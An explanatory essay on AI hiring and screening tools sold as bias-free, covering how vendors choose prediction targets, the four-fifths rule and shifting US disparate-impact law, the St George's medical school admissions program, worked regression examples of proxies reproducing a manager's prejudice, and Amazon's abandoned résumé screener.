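# AI hiring tools sold as bias-free: what they optimise and how they can reproduce a hiring manager's preferences

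## What hiring software predicts and what "bias-free" can mean

A screening tool is software that scores, ranks or filters job applicants before a person decides whom to interview. Some tools analyse résumés, while others analyse a recorded video, a questionnaire, or the way an applicant plays a short computer game. The vendors that build these tools and sell them to employers advertise speed and lower cost. Many also advertise fairness, claiming that software has none of a recruiter's prejudices.

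Employers usually hire in four stages: they source candidates by advertising or approaching people directly, screen the applications, interview the remaining candidates and make a selection. *Help Wanted* (Rieke and Bogen, 2018) traces the demand for automated screening to the online job boards of the 1990s, which made applying so easy that employers received far more applications, many from people without the desired qualifications. When it was published, a typical US employer took six weeks and spent roughly $4,000 to fill a post. It also observes that employers rarely use predictive tools to decide whom to hire but often use them to reject people automatically, so an applicant can be rejected before anyone has read the application.

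Vendors who sell hiring tools as bias-free are responding to a real problem. Decades of field studies have found that employers tend to discriminate against women and ethnic minorities, and *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) cites a meta-analysis suggesting that little improved over 25 years. A tool could have serious flaws and still improve on that record. Whether it does depends on two things that are easily confused: whether the tool passes different groups at similar rates, and whether its scores predict good work or only what a manager would have approved of.

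### How a vendor builds a screening tool

The standard example is a résumé scorer. Brookings' *Challenges for mitigating bias in algorithmic hiring*, a policy brief that shares two authors with the Raghavan study, outlines how one is built. The vendor and the employer first choose a target, the quantity the model will predict, such as an employee's sales figures or a manager's rating. They then collect the résumés of current employees and pair each one with that employee's value on the target. The vendor extracts features from each résumé, which are the measured facts the model takes as input, such as whether the résumé contains a phrase like "product manager" or "increased revenue".

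Next, a machine-learning program searches for the rule that best reproduces the target values from the features. In the simplest case, the rule is a set of weights. If employees with high sales used the phrase "increased revenue" more often than employees with low sales, the phrase gets a positive weight, and no person has to choose that weight or even look at it. The program then adds up the weights for a new applicant's features to get a score. The employer either rejects applicants below a cutoff score or reads applications in order from the highest score down.

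The target is this procedure's only link to good work. A feature gets its weight from its correlation with the target in the examples, and that correlation can be an accident or a side effect of who worked there before. Rieke and Bogen mention a résumé-screening company that found that its model treated the first name Jared and a history of high-school lacrosse as strong signals of success. Both are proxies, which are features that carry information about a protected trait, such as race or sex, without recording it directly.

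### Three kinds of target

Many tools predict a manager's judgement, such as a performance-review score or a past decision about whom to interview or hire. Ideal, a résumé screener that Rieke and Bogen examined, graded applicants from A to D based on the employer's earlier screening and hiring decisions, and let hiring managers click to agree or disagree with a grade. A manager's judgement can also enter the tool as a list of desired traits. The vendor Plum.io had experts review the client's job description and pick the most important items from a fixed set of competencies. A tool that uses such a list may not be fitted to outcomes at all, in which case the list replaces the prediction target.

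Other tools score how closely applicants resemble reference employees, the current staff whom an employer picks as examples of the kind of person it wants to hire. The vendor pymetrics compared applicants' game play with that of employees the client had chosen, and Good & Co., which sold personality questionnaires, advertised a way to "[r]eplicate your top performers". How far this differs from predicting a manager's judgement depends on how the employer picks the examples. If it picks the people with the best reviews, the tool scores applicants on their resemblance to people whom managers rated highly.

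The remaining kind of target is a measured job result, such as sales, output or how long people stay. These results come closest to the work itself, but they are not free of bias either. Rieke and Bogen describe an employer that wanted workers who would stay, and found that the best single predictor of tenure was the distance between a worker's home and the workplace. Distance also correlated strongly with race. Although tenure is not a manager's opinion, a model fitted to it would still have marked people down for living in more distant neighbourhoods.

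Ratings and reference employees are popular partly because they are easy to collect. The reviews are already on file, and a manager might need only an afternoon to name twenty good employees. Measured results require a number that exists for everyone in the job, is roughly comparable across them, and has had time to accumulate. Raghavan and colleagues point out that many companies keep no comprehensive and accessible data on performance, so a vendor has to use whatever the client has.

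The targets that are easier to measure leave things out. A rating misses whatever the manager failed to notice or valued wrongly. If a manager rates women half a point lower than men for the same work, a model that predicts those ratings perfectly will also put women half a point lower, and a study that checks the model against the ratings will find it perfectly accurate. Brookings makes the general point that such a model is valid, but for a biased outcome. A resemblance score misses people who would do the job well but differently from the reference employees, and it can reward traits those employees share for reasons unrelated to their work.

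Any tool built on employee data, whichever target it uses, also lacks performance data on the applicants the firm rejected. Suppose 1,000 people applied to a firm and it hired 100. The vendor can learn how those 100 performed, but it has no such data on the other 900. If managers turned away nearly everyone from certain colleges, the data contain almost no examples of how graduates of those colleges do in the job, and fitting the model more closely to the data will not supply them. The Brookings brief gives the example of an employer that has never hired from a historically Black college.

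Using past hiring decisions as the target formally closes this gap, since all 1,000 applicants have a recorded yes or no. But those records show only what managers decided, so all 900 rejected applicants count as unsuitable, including those who would have been excellent.

Raghavan and colleagues are more forgiving of vendors than this might suggest. They doubt that anyone can define an objective measure of a good employee, let alone collect data on one. They also repeat vendors' and advocates' reply that subjective evaluations, skewed samples and an emphasis on "fit" are at least as common in ordinary hiring. That seems to me a sound defence of using software at all.

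 It gives less support to the stronger claim, which vendors have also made, that the software is free of bias.

### What vendors claimed in 2019

The best count of vendors' claims about bias is now dated. In April 2019, Raghavan and colleagues started with 322 companies, most from a list of the best-funded recruiting start-ups, and kept those with an English-language website, a product for the screening stage and some visible use of prediction. That left 18 vendors. The team then reviewed everything on their websites, including white papers and webinars.

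Fifteen of the 18 vendors customised their assessments for the client or could do so. Eight built them from data on the client's past and current employees, and vendors generally let the client choose which outcome to predict. Fifteen vendors mentioned bias at least in the abstract, but only seven said anything about legal compliance or adverse impact in their own assessments, and only three named the four-fifths rule, the US rule of thumb for comparing groups' selection rates. For 13 vendors, the survey's summary table has no information on validation, meaning evidence that the scores predicted anything.

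Vendors often worded their claims confidently. HireVue offered "a highly valid, bias-mitigated assessment". PredictiveHire wrote that "AI bias is testable, hence fixable." Koru reported that its test "does not show bias against women or minority respondents" (the paper's table of quotations credits this line to pymetrics, but its text cites a Koru report). These claims date from one month in 2019, and Raghavan and colleagues caution that practices may have changed since. They could also see only what vendors chose to publish, so a vendor may have run a validation study that doesn't appear on its website.

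### Three meanings of "bias-free"

A vendor that calls its tool bias-free may mean that no protected trait is among the features. Brookings reports that vendors typically make sure of this. It is easy to check but doesn't establish much, because other features can act as proxies for those traits. For example, the employer that wanted workers who would stay had their home addresses, which can be a proxy for race.

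A vendor may instead use "bias-free" to mean that the tool passes different groups at similar rates. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the tool passes, and its impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the group that passes most often. Four federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule in the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). Under this rule, an impact ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, which means that a procedure that is neutral on its face selects a protected group at a substantially lower rate.

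The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, gives an example in its *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines Interpretation and Clarification*. An employer hires 48 of 80 white applicants, or 60%, and 12 of 40 Black applicants, or 30%. The impact ratio is 30/60, or 0.5, which indicates adverse impact. If the employer had hired 20 of the 40 Black applicants, or 50%, the ratio would have been 0.83, and the rule would not have indicated adverse impact despite the remaining gap of ten percentage points.

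The agencies did not intend the rule to settle every case. In one of their examples, an employer hires 3 of 20 men and 1 of 10 women. The ratio is 0.67, but the agencies would not infer adverse impact because the numbers are so small that one different choice would reverse the result. In another, a ban on applicants with arrest records disqualifies 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of non-Hispanic whites nationwide. The pass rates are 90% and 96%, so the ratio is 0.94, which satisfies the rule. The agencies would still find adverse impact, because the sample is large and Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be disqualified.

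Ranking can also create a disparity between groups. Suppose a tool passes 50 of 100 applicants from each of two groups, so the ratio of their selection rates is 1.0, and then ranks the 100 who passed by score. A recruiter with time for 20 interviews takes the top 20, and 16 of them come from one group. The ratio is now 4/16, or 0.25. Raghavan and colleagues found no accepted equivalent of the four-fifths rule for ranked lists. In practice, a vendor may pick a cutoff and test the ratio there.

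"Bias-free" can also mean that the tool predicts equally well for every group. Psychologists call a failure to do so differential validity, and selection rates do not reveal it. For example, suppose groups A and B each have 100 applicants, 50 of whom would do the job well, and the tool passes 50 from each group. In group A, it passes the 50 capable applicants. In group B, its scores are no better than chance, so about 25 of the 50 it passes will struggle, and it rejects about 25 capable people. This happens even though no protected trait is among the inputs and the impact ratio is 1.0. The employer may then conclude from its new hires that people from group B are worse at the job, a harm that the Brookings brief specifically warns about.

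A tool can also fail the four-fifths rule without misjudging anyone. Suppose 60 of the 100 applicants in group A would do the job well, but only 40 of the 100 in group B would, perhaps because of where the employer advertised. A perfectly accurate tool passes 60% of group A and 40% of group B. The ratio of the two rates is 0.67, below the rule's threshold of 0.8.

A tool's overall accuracy doesn't show whether it is free of bias. If one group makes up 95% of applicants, a model can be right about all of them, wrong about everyone else, and still be 95% accurate. Equal accuracy across groups isn't enough either, because accuracy is measured against the chosen target. If that target is a skewed rating, a tool that predicts it equally well for men and women will keep the skew in its predictions.

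### Why similar selection rates took the place of proof

Every vendor in the 2019 survey that made a concrete claim about fairness defined it as similar selection rates, one of the three meanings above, and expressed it in terms of the four-fifths rule. They did so mostly because of US law.

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits job discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Courts recognise two forms of discrimination: disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected trait, and disparate impact, which involves practices that look neutral but disadvantage one group more than others. Disparate impact dates back to the 1971 Supreme Court case *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* As the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel recounts in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the company required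 a high-school education or passing a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers, and neither was significantly related to doing the job. The Court held that the requirements were unlawful even without discriminatory intent.

A disparate-impact case now has three steps. First, the complaining party shows that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer can answer that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the complaining party can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

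At the middle step, an employer usually defends a test or screening tool with evidence that it is valid, meaning that its scores indicate how well a person will do the job. The Uniform Guidelines accept three kinds of study. One shows statistically that scores predict or correlate with important elements of job performance. Another shows that the test's content represents the job, as a coding exercise does for a programmer. The third shows that the test measures a characteristic, such as leadership, that matters for success in the job.

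Validation studies cost money and can have unfavourable results, and an employer whose selection process shows no adverse impact does not have to produce one. The EEOC document states, "If there is no adverse impact, there is no validation requirement under the Guidelines." The agencies still encourage employers to use valid procedures. But a vendor that keeps every impact ratio above 0.8 has, in most circumstances, relieved its client of any legal duty to show that the scores are valid. The client can still insist on validation, which Raghavan and colleagues conclude is then a business decision.

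Vendors reach the ratio through de-biasing. They build a model, test it for adverse impact, remove or down-weight the features that contribute most to the disparity, and repeat until measured differences between groups fall below a chosen limit. The Brookings brief gives the example of a résumé model that favours lacrosse players, who tend to be affluent white men. The vendor blocks the word "lacrosse" and hopes the model will find a substitute, such as "team", that works equally well for everyone. HireVue and pymetrics both reported that removing features this way could greatly reduce adverse impact with little loss of accuracy.

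A more direct way to equalise selection rates is to rank applicants within each group and take the top 10% of each, which also keeps the best-scoring people in every group. The US Employment Service reported scores on its General Aptitude Test Battery as percentiles within ethnic groups for this reason, but Congress banned the practice in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. Vendors therefore use race and sex while building the model but leave both out of the finished product, so that no applicant's score depends directly on either. Discarding features that contribute to a disparity can also discard useful information, and it doesn't fix differential validity, where the model predicts more accurately for some groups than for others. Fixing that may require more varied features and more examples of people who succeeded.

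The legal basis for adverse-impact and validation requirements has become much less secure. In *Title VII and AI* (2023), the EEOC discussed how existing adverse-impact requirements may apply to AI selection tools. On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional. In its view, selection procedures are presumptively job-related, an employer need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and the validation rules are unlawful. The EEOC has decided to stop investigations based on disparate impact, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC's regulatory agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027, rescinding the agency's interpretive parts of the Guidelines.

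The opinion does not have the force of law, as the law firm Crowell & Moring noted in *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), and private plaintiffs can still sue employers under the statute. Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, defends disparate impact in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) as one of the few existing means of holding automated hiring systems to account. Burrows argues that the statute's test for a résumé scorer, as for any older screening device, is whether it measures what the job requires.

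The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion argues that even a race-neutral action is intentional discrimination when its purpose is to alter racial balance. This may be the most difficult part of the opinion for vendors. If courts accept it, a vendor that removes a feature because it lowers one race's selection rate could expose its client to a disparate-treatment claim. Raghavan and colleagues knew of no court challenge to algorithmic de-biasing when they wrote in 2019, and they asked the EEOC to clarify its position.

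## How St George's medical school automated its selectors' decisions

In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London and one of its admissions assessors, began writing a program to screen applications. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, the assessors rejected three-quarters of applicants on the written form alone, and about 70% of those interviewed received an offer. Franglen wanted to reduce the time spent reading forms and hoped to remove inconsistencies between assessors.

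Franglen studied how he and his fellow assessors sorted applicants, wrote a program to imitate their decisions, and adjusted its rules until the results matched. In 1979 the assessors and the program both graded that year's applicants. *A Blot on the Profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, reports a 90–95% correlation between the program's gradings and the selection panel's. IEEE Spectrum describes the result as agreement 90 to 95% of the time, which is a different measure, but either would make the program a close copy. By 1982 the program was doing all of the initial selection. Neither account mentions comparing the gradings with how students later did at medical school.

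The national application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth. It then gave worse scores to people it classed as non-Caucasian, and to women, regardless of their academic record. The Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that enforced Britain's Race Relations Act, later found that a non-European name alone could take 15 points off an applicant's score and that women lost three points on average.

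Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, discovered this by accident. In *A racist episode a necessary reminder* (Collier, 2020), he recalls walking past an open office door in November 1986 and seeing an administrator, William Evans, processing applications. The screen showed questions about sex and ethnicity. Collier asked Evans to enter the current applicant as male and Caucasian, and the program returned a score of 19. Entered as female and non-Caucasian, the same applicant scored 37. Lower scores were better, and Evans explained that the school would interview an applicant who scored 19 and reject one who scored 37. The 18-point difference equals the 15 points for race plus the three for sex that the commission reported. When Franglen walked in and Collier told him the program was illegal, Franglen answered, "It used to be worse".

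Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke, a psychiatrist, reported the school to the commission, which concluded in February 1988 that the school had discriminated. As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year (3%) may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or race. The school interviewed about 500 applicants a year, so up to 12% of the interview places may have gone to the wrong people. Over the four years in which the program did all the screening, it could have affected around 240 people. The school tried to trace them and, by the time of the editorial, had offered places to three. The commission decided against serving the formal notice that the Act allowed.

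People at St George's had several chances to stop the program earlier. Collier writes that a senior committee reviewed it before the school formally adopted it and saw nothing wrong. He also writes that when Evans raised concerns in 1984, his manager told him to keep the matter confidential. IEEE Spectrum describes an internal review in which the reviewers noticed the rules about names and birthplaces. Franglen assured them that those rules came from data on earlier admissions and would have only a marginal effect. The rules presumably did come from that data, but that was no defence, since rules that copied the selectors' prejudice would have come from it too.

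The bias was not visible in the school's overall figures either. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School, so St George's looked better than many of its rivals. Lowry and Macpherson found this more worrying than reassuring, because it suggested that other schools might be discriminating too. They also pointed out that the share of minority students means little without the share of minority applicants, which nobody knew. Calculating an impact ratio requires both numbers. The commission recommended adding a question about racial origin to the application form so that schools could be monitored, although schools might also misuse the answers.

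Lowry and Macpherson wrote that the program had added no bias and was "merely reflecting that already in the system". If the school had scrapped the program and gone back to its panel, the panel would have applied the same preferences, without a visible 15-point penalty for anyone to find.

In US legal terms, the program's penalties were disparate treatment, and a modern vendor would leave race and sex out of the finished product. It is harder to say what a model copies from a biased manager when the model has no information on group membership.

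### What regression learns from a biased manager

Suppose a manager rates applicants according to this rule:

Rating = skill − 10 × group + noise

Skill averages 50 points with a standard deviation of 10. Group is 1 for people in group B and 0 for people in group A. Half of the applicants are in each group. Noise is the manager's day-to-day inconsistency, and it averages zero. Skill has the same distribution in both groups, so the manager is taking 10 points off everyone in group B for no good reason.

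A vendor now fits a linear model to these ratings. We assume, in the vendor's favour, that the model includes a perfect measure of skill. The model leaves out group but includes one other feature, such as a hobby or a phrase on a résumé, which 60% of group B and 10% of group A have. This feature is unrelated to skill and is purely a proxy for group.

Regression picks the weights that make the squared differences between the model's scores and the manager's ratings as small as possible. Skill gets a weight of 1. Because the proxy is unrelated to skill, its weight is the covariance between the rating and the proxy, divided by the variance of the proxy:

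- Overall, 35% of applicants have the proxy, so its variance is 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.2275.
- People who are in group B and have the proxy make up 30% of applicants. If the two were unrelated, the figure would be 0.5 × 0.35, or 17.5%. The covariance between group and proxy is the difference, 0.125.
- The manager takes off 10 points for group, so the weight is −10 × 0.125 / 0.2275, or about −5.5.

Comparing average deductions is a more intuitive way to get the same number. Of the people with the proxy, 86% are in group B, so the manager has deducted an average of 8.6 points from them. Of the people without it, 31% are in group B, so their average deduction is 3.1 points. The regression attributes the 5.5-point difference to the proxy because no other feature can account for it.

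The model then takes 5.5 points off everyone who has the proxy, which is 60% of group B and 10% of group A. On average, group B loses 0.6 × 5.5 points and group A loses 0.1 × 5.5, which leaves a gap of about 2.7 points. The manager's gap was 10 points, so the model reproduces a little over a quarter of it.

Even with different numbers, that fraction would equal the R-squared of a linear regression that predicts group membership from the model's features. Call this regression's output "predicted group". The rating is skill minus 10 times group, plus noise that no feature can predict, so the fitted score is skill minus 10 times predicted group. The gap between the groups' average scores is therefore 10 times the gap in their average predicted group. Because group is either 0 or 1, the gap in average predicted group equals the covariance between group and predicted group, divided by the variance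 of group. Regression errors are uncorrelated with the predictions, so that covariance equals the variance of predicted group. The gap in average predicted group is then the variance of predicted group divided by the variance of group, which is the definition of R-squared.

In this set-up, the share of the manager's penalty that remains equals the R-squared from predicting group from the features. With one proxy, it is 0.125² / (0.2275 × 0.25), or 0.27. This result assumes a linear model, plenty of data, and skill and noise that are unrelated to group. It would need adjusting if the groups differed in skill.

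A tool with many features can keep most of the penalty while giving each proxy only a small weight. Suppose the vendor has several proxies like this one, each occurring independently of the others within each group. Two of them carry 43% of the penalty, five carry 65%, and ten carry 79%. The individual weights shrink as the number of proxies grows. With ten, each weight is only −1.6 points, so someone reading the list of weights would probably not notice anything wrong. Résumés can contain hundreds of features. At St George's, the program assigned race directly from surname and birthplace, so the R-squared was presumably close to 1 and nearly the whole penalty got through.

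The result also suggests that a vendor can check for this problem without knowing how biased the manager was, by trying to predict applicants' group from its features. If it can't, a linear model on those features can't reproduce the penalty.

### The cutoff decides whether the tool fails

Whether a gap of 2.7 points breaks the four-fifths rule depends on how many people the employer passes. In the model with one proxy, if we drop the constant term, the score is just skill, minus 5.5 for anyone with the proxy. If the cutoff is 58, people without the proxy need a skill of at least 58, which 21.2% of them have. People with the proxy need at least 63.5, which only 8.9% of them have. Weighting these rates by the share of each group that has the proxy gives pass rates of about 20.0% for group A and 13.8% for group B. The impact ratio is 0.69, which fails the four-fifths rule.

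If the cutoff is lowered to 45, the tool passes 67.0% of group A and 56.5% of group B, a ratio of 0.84. The model, the weights and the manager's prejudice haven't changed. The ratio changes because a bell curve thins out quickly towards its upper end, so lowering people's scores by a few points removes a larger fraction of those who would pass a high cutoff than of those who would pass a low one. An employer with many applicants for each job will tend to use a high cutoff, but a vendor could test the tool at a low one and truthfully report that it passed.

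The model is still much less biased than the manager it copies. If the noise in the manager's ratings has a standard deviation of 10 points, and the manager picks as many people as the model does at a cutoff of 58, the manager would select about 25.3% of group A and 8.5% of group B, a ratio of 0.34. A vendor could accurately say that its tool reduces bias even though the tool still has an adverse impact.

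### What thirty ratings can support

This assumes there are enough ratings to estimate the weights well. An employer with 30 people in a job has 30 ratings, and only ten or eleven of those people would have the proxy.

With rating noise of 10 points, the standard error of the proxy's weight is about 4.2. This is the standard deviation of the unexplained variation in the ratings (10.9, including the part of the group penalty that the proxy misses) divided by the square root of 30 × 0.2275. The true weight is −5.5, but the fitted weight could easily fall between −14 and +3. About one time in eleven, the model would give the proxy a positive weight. If the manager had no prejudice at all, chance alone would produce a weight of at least 5.5 points in either direction about 15% of the time. Reducing the standard error to one point would take around 520 ratings.

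More features make this worse, because the same 30 ratings have to determine every weight. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, says fitted weights need 15 or 20 observations per predictor to do better on new cases than equal weights. On that rule, 30 ratings can support two features at most. Armstrong (2001), in *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, a review of models fitted to experts' judgements, suggests using more than 100 cases when they come from real life. Some fitting methods pull uncertain weights towards zero, which limits the error but can't supply information missing from the ratings.

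A model fitted to a small team's ratings may fail to copy the manager's prejudice, copy it at twice its strength, or penalise some harmless trait that happened to be common among people with low ratings. The employer can't tell which has happened from how well the model fits those same ratings.

### Models of judges that beat the judges

Psychologists had studied this kind of copying well before St George's tried it, and most of them were enthusiastic. The method is called policy capturing, or judgmental bootstrapping (unrelated to the statistical resampling technique called the bootstrap). A researcher gives an expert a set of cases, each described by a few numbers, and fits a regression to the expert's judgements. The equation then replaces the expert. Surprisingly, it often predicts actual outcomes better than the expert does, even though it was fitted only to the expert's judgements.

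In *A Circuitous Route to Bootstrapping Selection Procedures*, the psychologist Rorer (1971) told a conference on medical education that medical schools should fit equations to their past admissions decisions and use them at least for initial screening. It is unclear whether Franglen knew of this proposal, but what he built closely resembled it.

In the best-known test, *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970), 29 clinical psychologists each judged whether 861 psychiatric patients were psychotic or neurotic, using 11 scores from a personality questionnaire. The patients' diagnoses were already clear. Goldberg fitted a linear model to each psychologist's judgements and compared both with the actual diagnoses. The model was more accurate than the psychologist it was fitted to in 86% of comparisons. When Goldberg built the models on a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they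 were still more accurate in 72% of comparisons. In one clinic's sample, models built on only 33 patients were more accurate in 62%.

The gains were small, though. The typical psychologist's judgements correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical model's scores correlated 0.31.

Goldberg used an equation that shows where the gain comes from:

Accuracy of the judge = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

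Accuracy of the model = G × Re

Every term is a correlation. Re measures how well the best linear formula can predict the true outcome from the available information. Rs measures how well a linear formula can predict the judge's decisions, so it falls when the judge is inconsistent. G measures how closely the two formulas agree, and so whether the judge gives weight to the right things. C is positive if the judge's departures from the formula contain some insight.

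Replacing the judge with the model removes Rs, which raises accuracy, and removes the term with C, which usually lowers it. For Goldberg's typical psychologist, G was 0.68, Re was 0.46, Rs was 0.77 and C was 0.08. Removing the inconsistency raised accuracy by about 0.07, and removing the insight lowered it by about 0.05. The model was slightly more accurate because the psychologists were fairly inconsistent and their exceptions to their own rules added little accuracy.

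Rorer reached a similar conclusion by simulation. He simulated 11 admissions officers, each with a different rule for combining three scores, and added random error until an officer's two rounds of judgements on the same applicants correlated at only 0.60. Linear models fitted to one round of judgements mostly predicted the next round better than the original judgements did, even though most of the rules were not linear. Rorer's explanation was that the model could "figure out what the judge is trying to do" and then do it every time.

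Averaging several judges' ratings also removes noise, which leaves a model less to improve on. The average judgement of Goldberg's 29 psychologists correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, while a model of that average correlated 0.33. An employer whose ratings combine several assessors' opinions can therefore expect less from this method than one that relies on a single manager.

Armstrong found 11 published comparisons of experts with models of those experts. The model won eight, tied two and lost one. This is a good record overall, but the three comparisons about personnel selection are the least impressive part of it:

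- Roose and Doherty modelled 16 sales managers' predictions about life-insurance agents. The gain was negligible.
- Dougherty, Ebert and Callender modelled three interviewers at a company. The models did much better than two of them and tied with the third, but the interviewers' own predictions correlated only about 0.06 with later performance ratings, so there was very little accuracy to improve on.
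- Ganzach, Kluger and Klayman modelled 116 military interviewers who had assessed 26,197 Israeli conscripts. The models did slightly worse than the interviewers, with a correlation of 0.216 against 0.230.

There is stronger evidence for the broader claim that formulas combine information better than people do. In *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues pooled studies of hiring and admissions and found that predictions were consistently and substantially less valid when people combined the information themselves. But their meta-analysis covers formulas in general, many of which use weights that did not come from a human judge.

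### Why the prejudice stays when the noise goes

A regression can separate a judge's policy from the judge's noise because noise averages out over many cases. A prejudice that the judge applies every time doesn't average out, so the regression can't separate it from the policy. In Goldberg's equation, the prejudice lowers G, which is the same for the judge and the model.

The table shows both effects by comparing the manager from the earlier example with two models. All three select 17% of applicants. One model has group as an input, roughly as St George's program did, and the other has only the single proxy for group.

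| Who selects | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio | Correlation with skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The manager | 25.3% | 8.5% | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| Model with group as an input | 28.1% | 5.7% | 0.20 | 0.89 |
| Model with one proxy | 20.0% | 13.8% | 0.69 | 0.97 |

Both models are far better than the manager at finding skilled people, although the correlations are unrealistically high because the example gives the models a perfect measure of skill. But the model that has group as an input also selects fewer people from group B than the manager did. The noise in the manager's decisions sometimes led to a member of group B being selected by luck. Without that noise, the 10-point penalty applies every time and is larger relative to the remaining spread in scores. Armstrong makes a related point about academic journals, which is that researchers with surprising findings should hope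 that the reviewing is unreliable, because reviewers tend to be biased against such findings.

This qualifies Lowry and Macpherson's statement that the program added no bias. An exact copy of a panel's average policy can still produce more lopsided selections than the panel did, because it removes the noise in the panel's decisions. At St George's the effect was probably modest, because there was not much noise to remove. If the program's scores correlated at least 0.90 with the panel's gradings, noise and everything else the program missed accounted for at most about a fifth of the variation in those gradings.

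The same example shows why agreement with the panel was a poor test of the program. A model that scored people purely on skill, with no penalty, would already have a high correlation, 0.89, with a perfectly consistent version of this manager. To match the manager more closely, the model has to learn the penalty. Anyone who keeps adjusting a program until it agrees with a biased panel, as Franglen did, will be pushed towards including the bias.

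Psychologists knew about this limit. Goldberg quotes a warning from Cronbach and Gleser's 1965 book that if judges share a misconception about the value of some information, a model of them will weight it wrongly too. Armstrong describes a much older case, from around 1917, in which a researcher named Hughes had experts rate 500 ears of corn for their likely yield and fitted a model to the ratings. The model matched the experts closely but correlated only weakly with the actual yield, because the experts put too much weight on the length of the ear. In the study of Israeli conscripts, interviewers gave higher ratings to people who seemed independent, and the models applied that preference to everyone. The researchers tested the ratings against later disciplinary offences, though there is no obvious reason to expect independent people to commit fewer of them.

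Some of the favourable evidence also has a weakness that matters for hiring. To show that a model beats a human judge, a researcher needs something to check their predictions against, and in selection studies this is often another person's opinion. Dawes fitted a model to the decisions of a University of Oregon committee that admitted doctoral students in psychology. He reported that the committee's ratings correlated 0.19 with the faculty's later ratings of the students, while the model's scores correlated 0.25. If the faculty and the committee shared a prejudice, a model that copied it would look more accurate as a result. Studies that used grades or diagnoses are less exposed to this problem, but not free of it.

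Dawes's later work suggests that the value of these models did not come from the judge's weights. In all five data sets compared in the 1979 paper, a formula that weighted every predictor equally did better than the models of judges. For the Oregon faculty ratings, the equal-weights formula had a correlation of 0.48. Weights chosen at random, but with the correct sign, did about as well on average as weights copied from judges. Dawes concluded that experts are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining the information.

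This weakens an employer's case for fitting a model to a manager's ratings. The manager can say which facts about an applicant matter and whether each counts for or against them, and a simple formula can add them up. The employer gets consistency without reproducing the manager's weights. Prejudice can still influence which facts are chosen, but someone has to write that choice down. Where the employer has good data on actual results, Armstrong recommends fitting a model to those instead.

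Rorer also argued that fitting an equation to past decisions makes a policy explicit and so opens it to question, and that an equation is easier to change than a committee's attitudes. St George's partly supports this. Collier could enter the same applicant twice, changing only sex and race, and see the difference, which no one could have done with a human assessor. But by then the program had been doing all the initial selection for about four years. The commission's main criticism of the staff was that many of them did not know what the program contained, and that those who did had failed to report the bias.

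## Two résumé screeners trained on past hiring decisions

The St George's program learned only from the selectors' gradings, so its data could not show where the selectors were wrong. Employers often keep fuller records of who applied, whom a recruiter interviewed and who got an offer. A model trained on the later stages might learn something the recruiters didn't know. Two large companies trained résumé screeners on past applications for technical jobs. Amazon abandoned its tool, which marked down résumés containing the word "women's". At the other company, which the economist Bo Cowgill does not name, the tool found good software engineers whom the recruiters would have rejected.

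### What Reuters reported about Amazon

The public account of Amazon's tool rests on one news report, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), whose sources were five anonymous people familiar with the project. A team in Edinburgh, which grew to about a dozen people, began the work in 2014. It built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and trained them to recognise some 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The tool rated candidates from one to five stars.

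By 2015 the company had realised that the tool's ratings of candidates for software developer and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The tool penalised the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and marked down graduates of two women's colleges, which the sources did not name. It gave little weight to skills that most applicants shared, such as programming languages, and favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Engineers edited the models to treat the terms they had found neutrally, but other terms could still disadvantage women.

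Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017 because executives had lost hope for the project. Besides being biased, the tool often recommended unqualified people, and its results were almost random. According to Dastin's sources, recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that recruiters had looked at the recommendations.

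Later accounts simplify the story or add to it. *Amazon Reportedly Killed an AI Recruitment System* (Meyer, 2018) ran under a headline that gave discrimination as the reason for ending the project. People Matters' *Amazon scraps AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* said that the tool "was rejecting women candidates", although Dastin reported low scores, not rejections. Goodman's *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women* added that few Amazon engineers had presumably attended the two colleges, a reasonable guess that was not in the original report.

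Dastin does not say what the models were trained to predict, only that they learned from ten years of résumés, most of them from men. This is a serious gap, because a shortage of women in the data doesn't necessarily lead a model to penalise them. Suppose 9,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and the company hires 5% of each. Nothing in that data would lead a model that predicts hiring to give "women's" a negative weight, since people with the word on their résumés were hired at the same rate as everyone else. The weight turns negative if the company hired those people less often than similar applicants.

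A model that scores résumés on their resemblance to earlier ones can mark down any unusual word, even if the few people who used it did well. Goodman describes Amazon's tool this way. Adding more women's résumés would help this kind of model, but it wouldn't fix one that had learned from recruiters who turned women down.

### An experiment with randomised interviews

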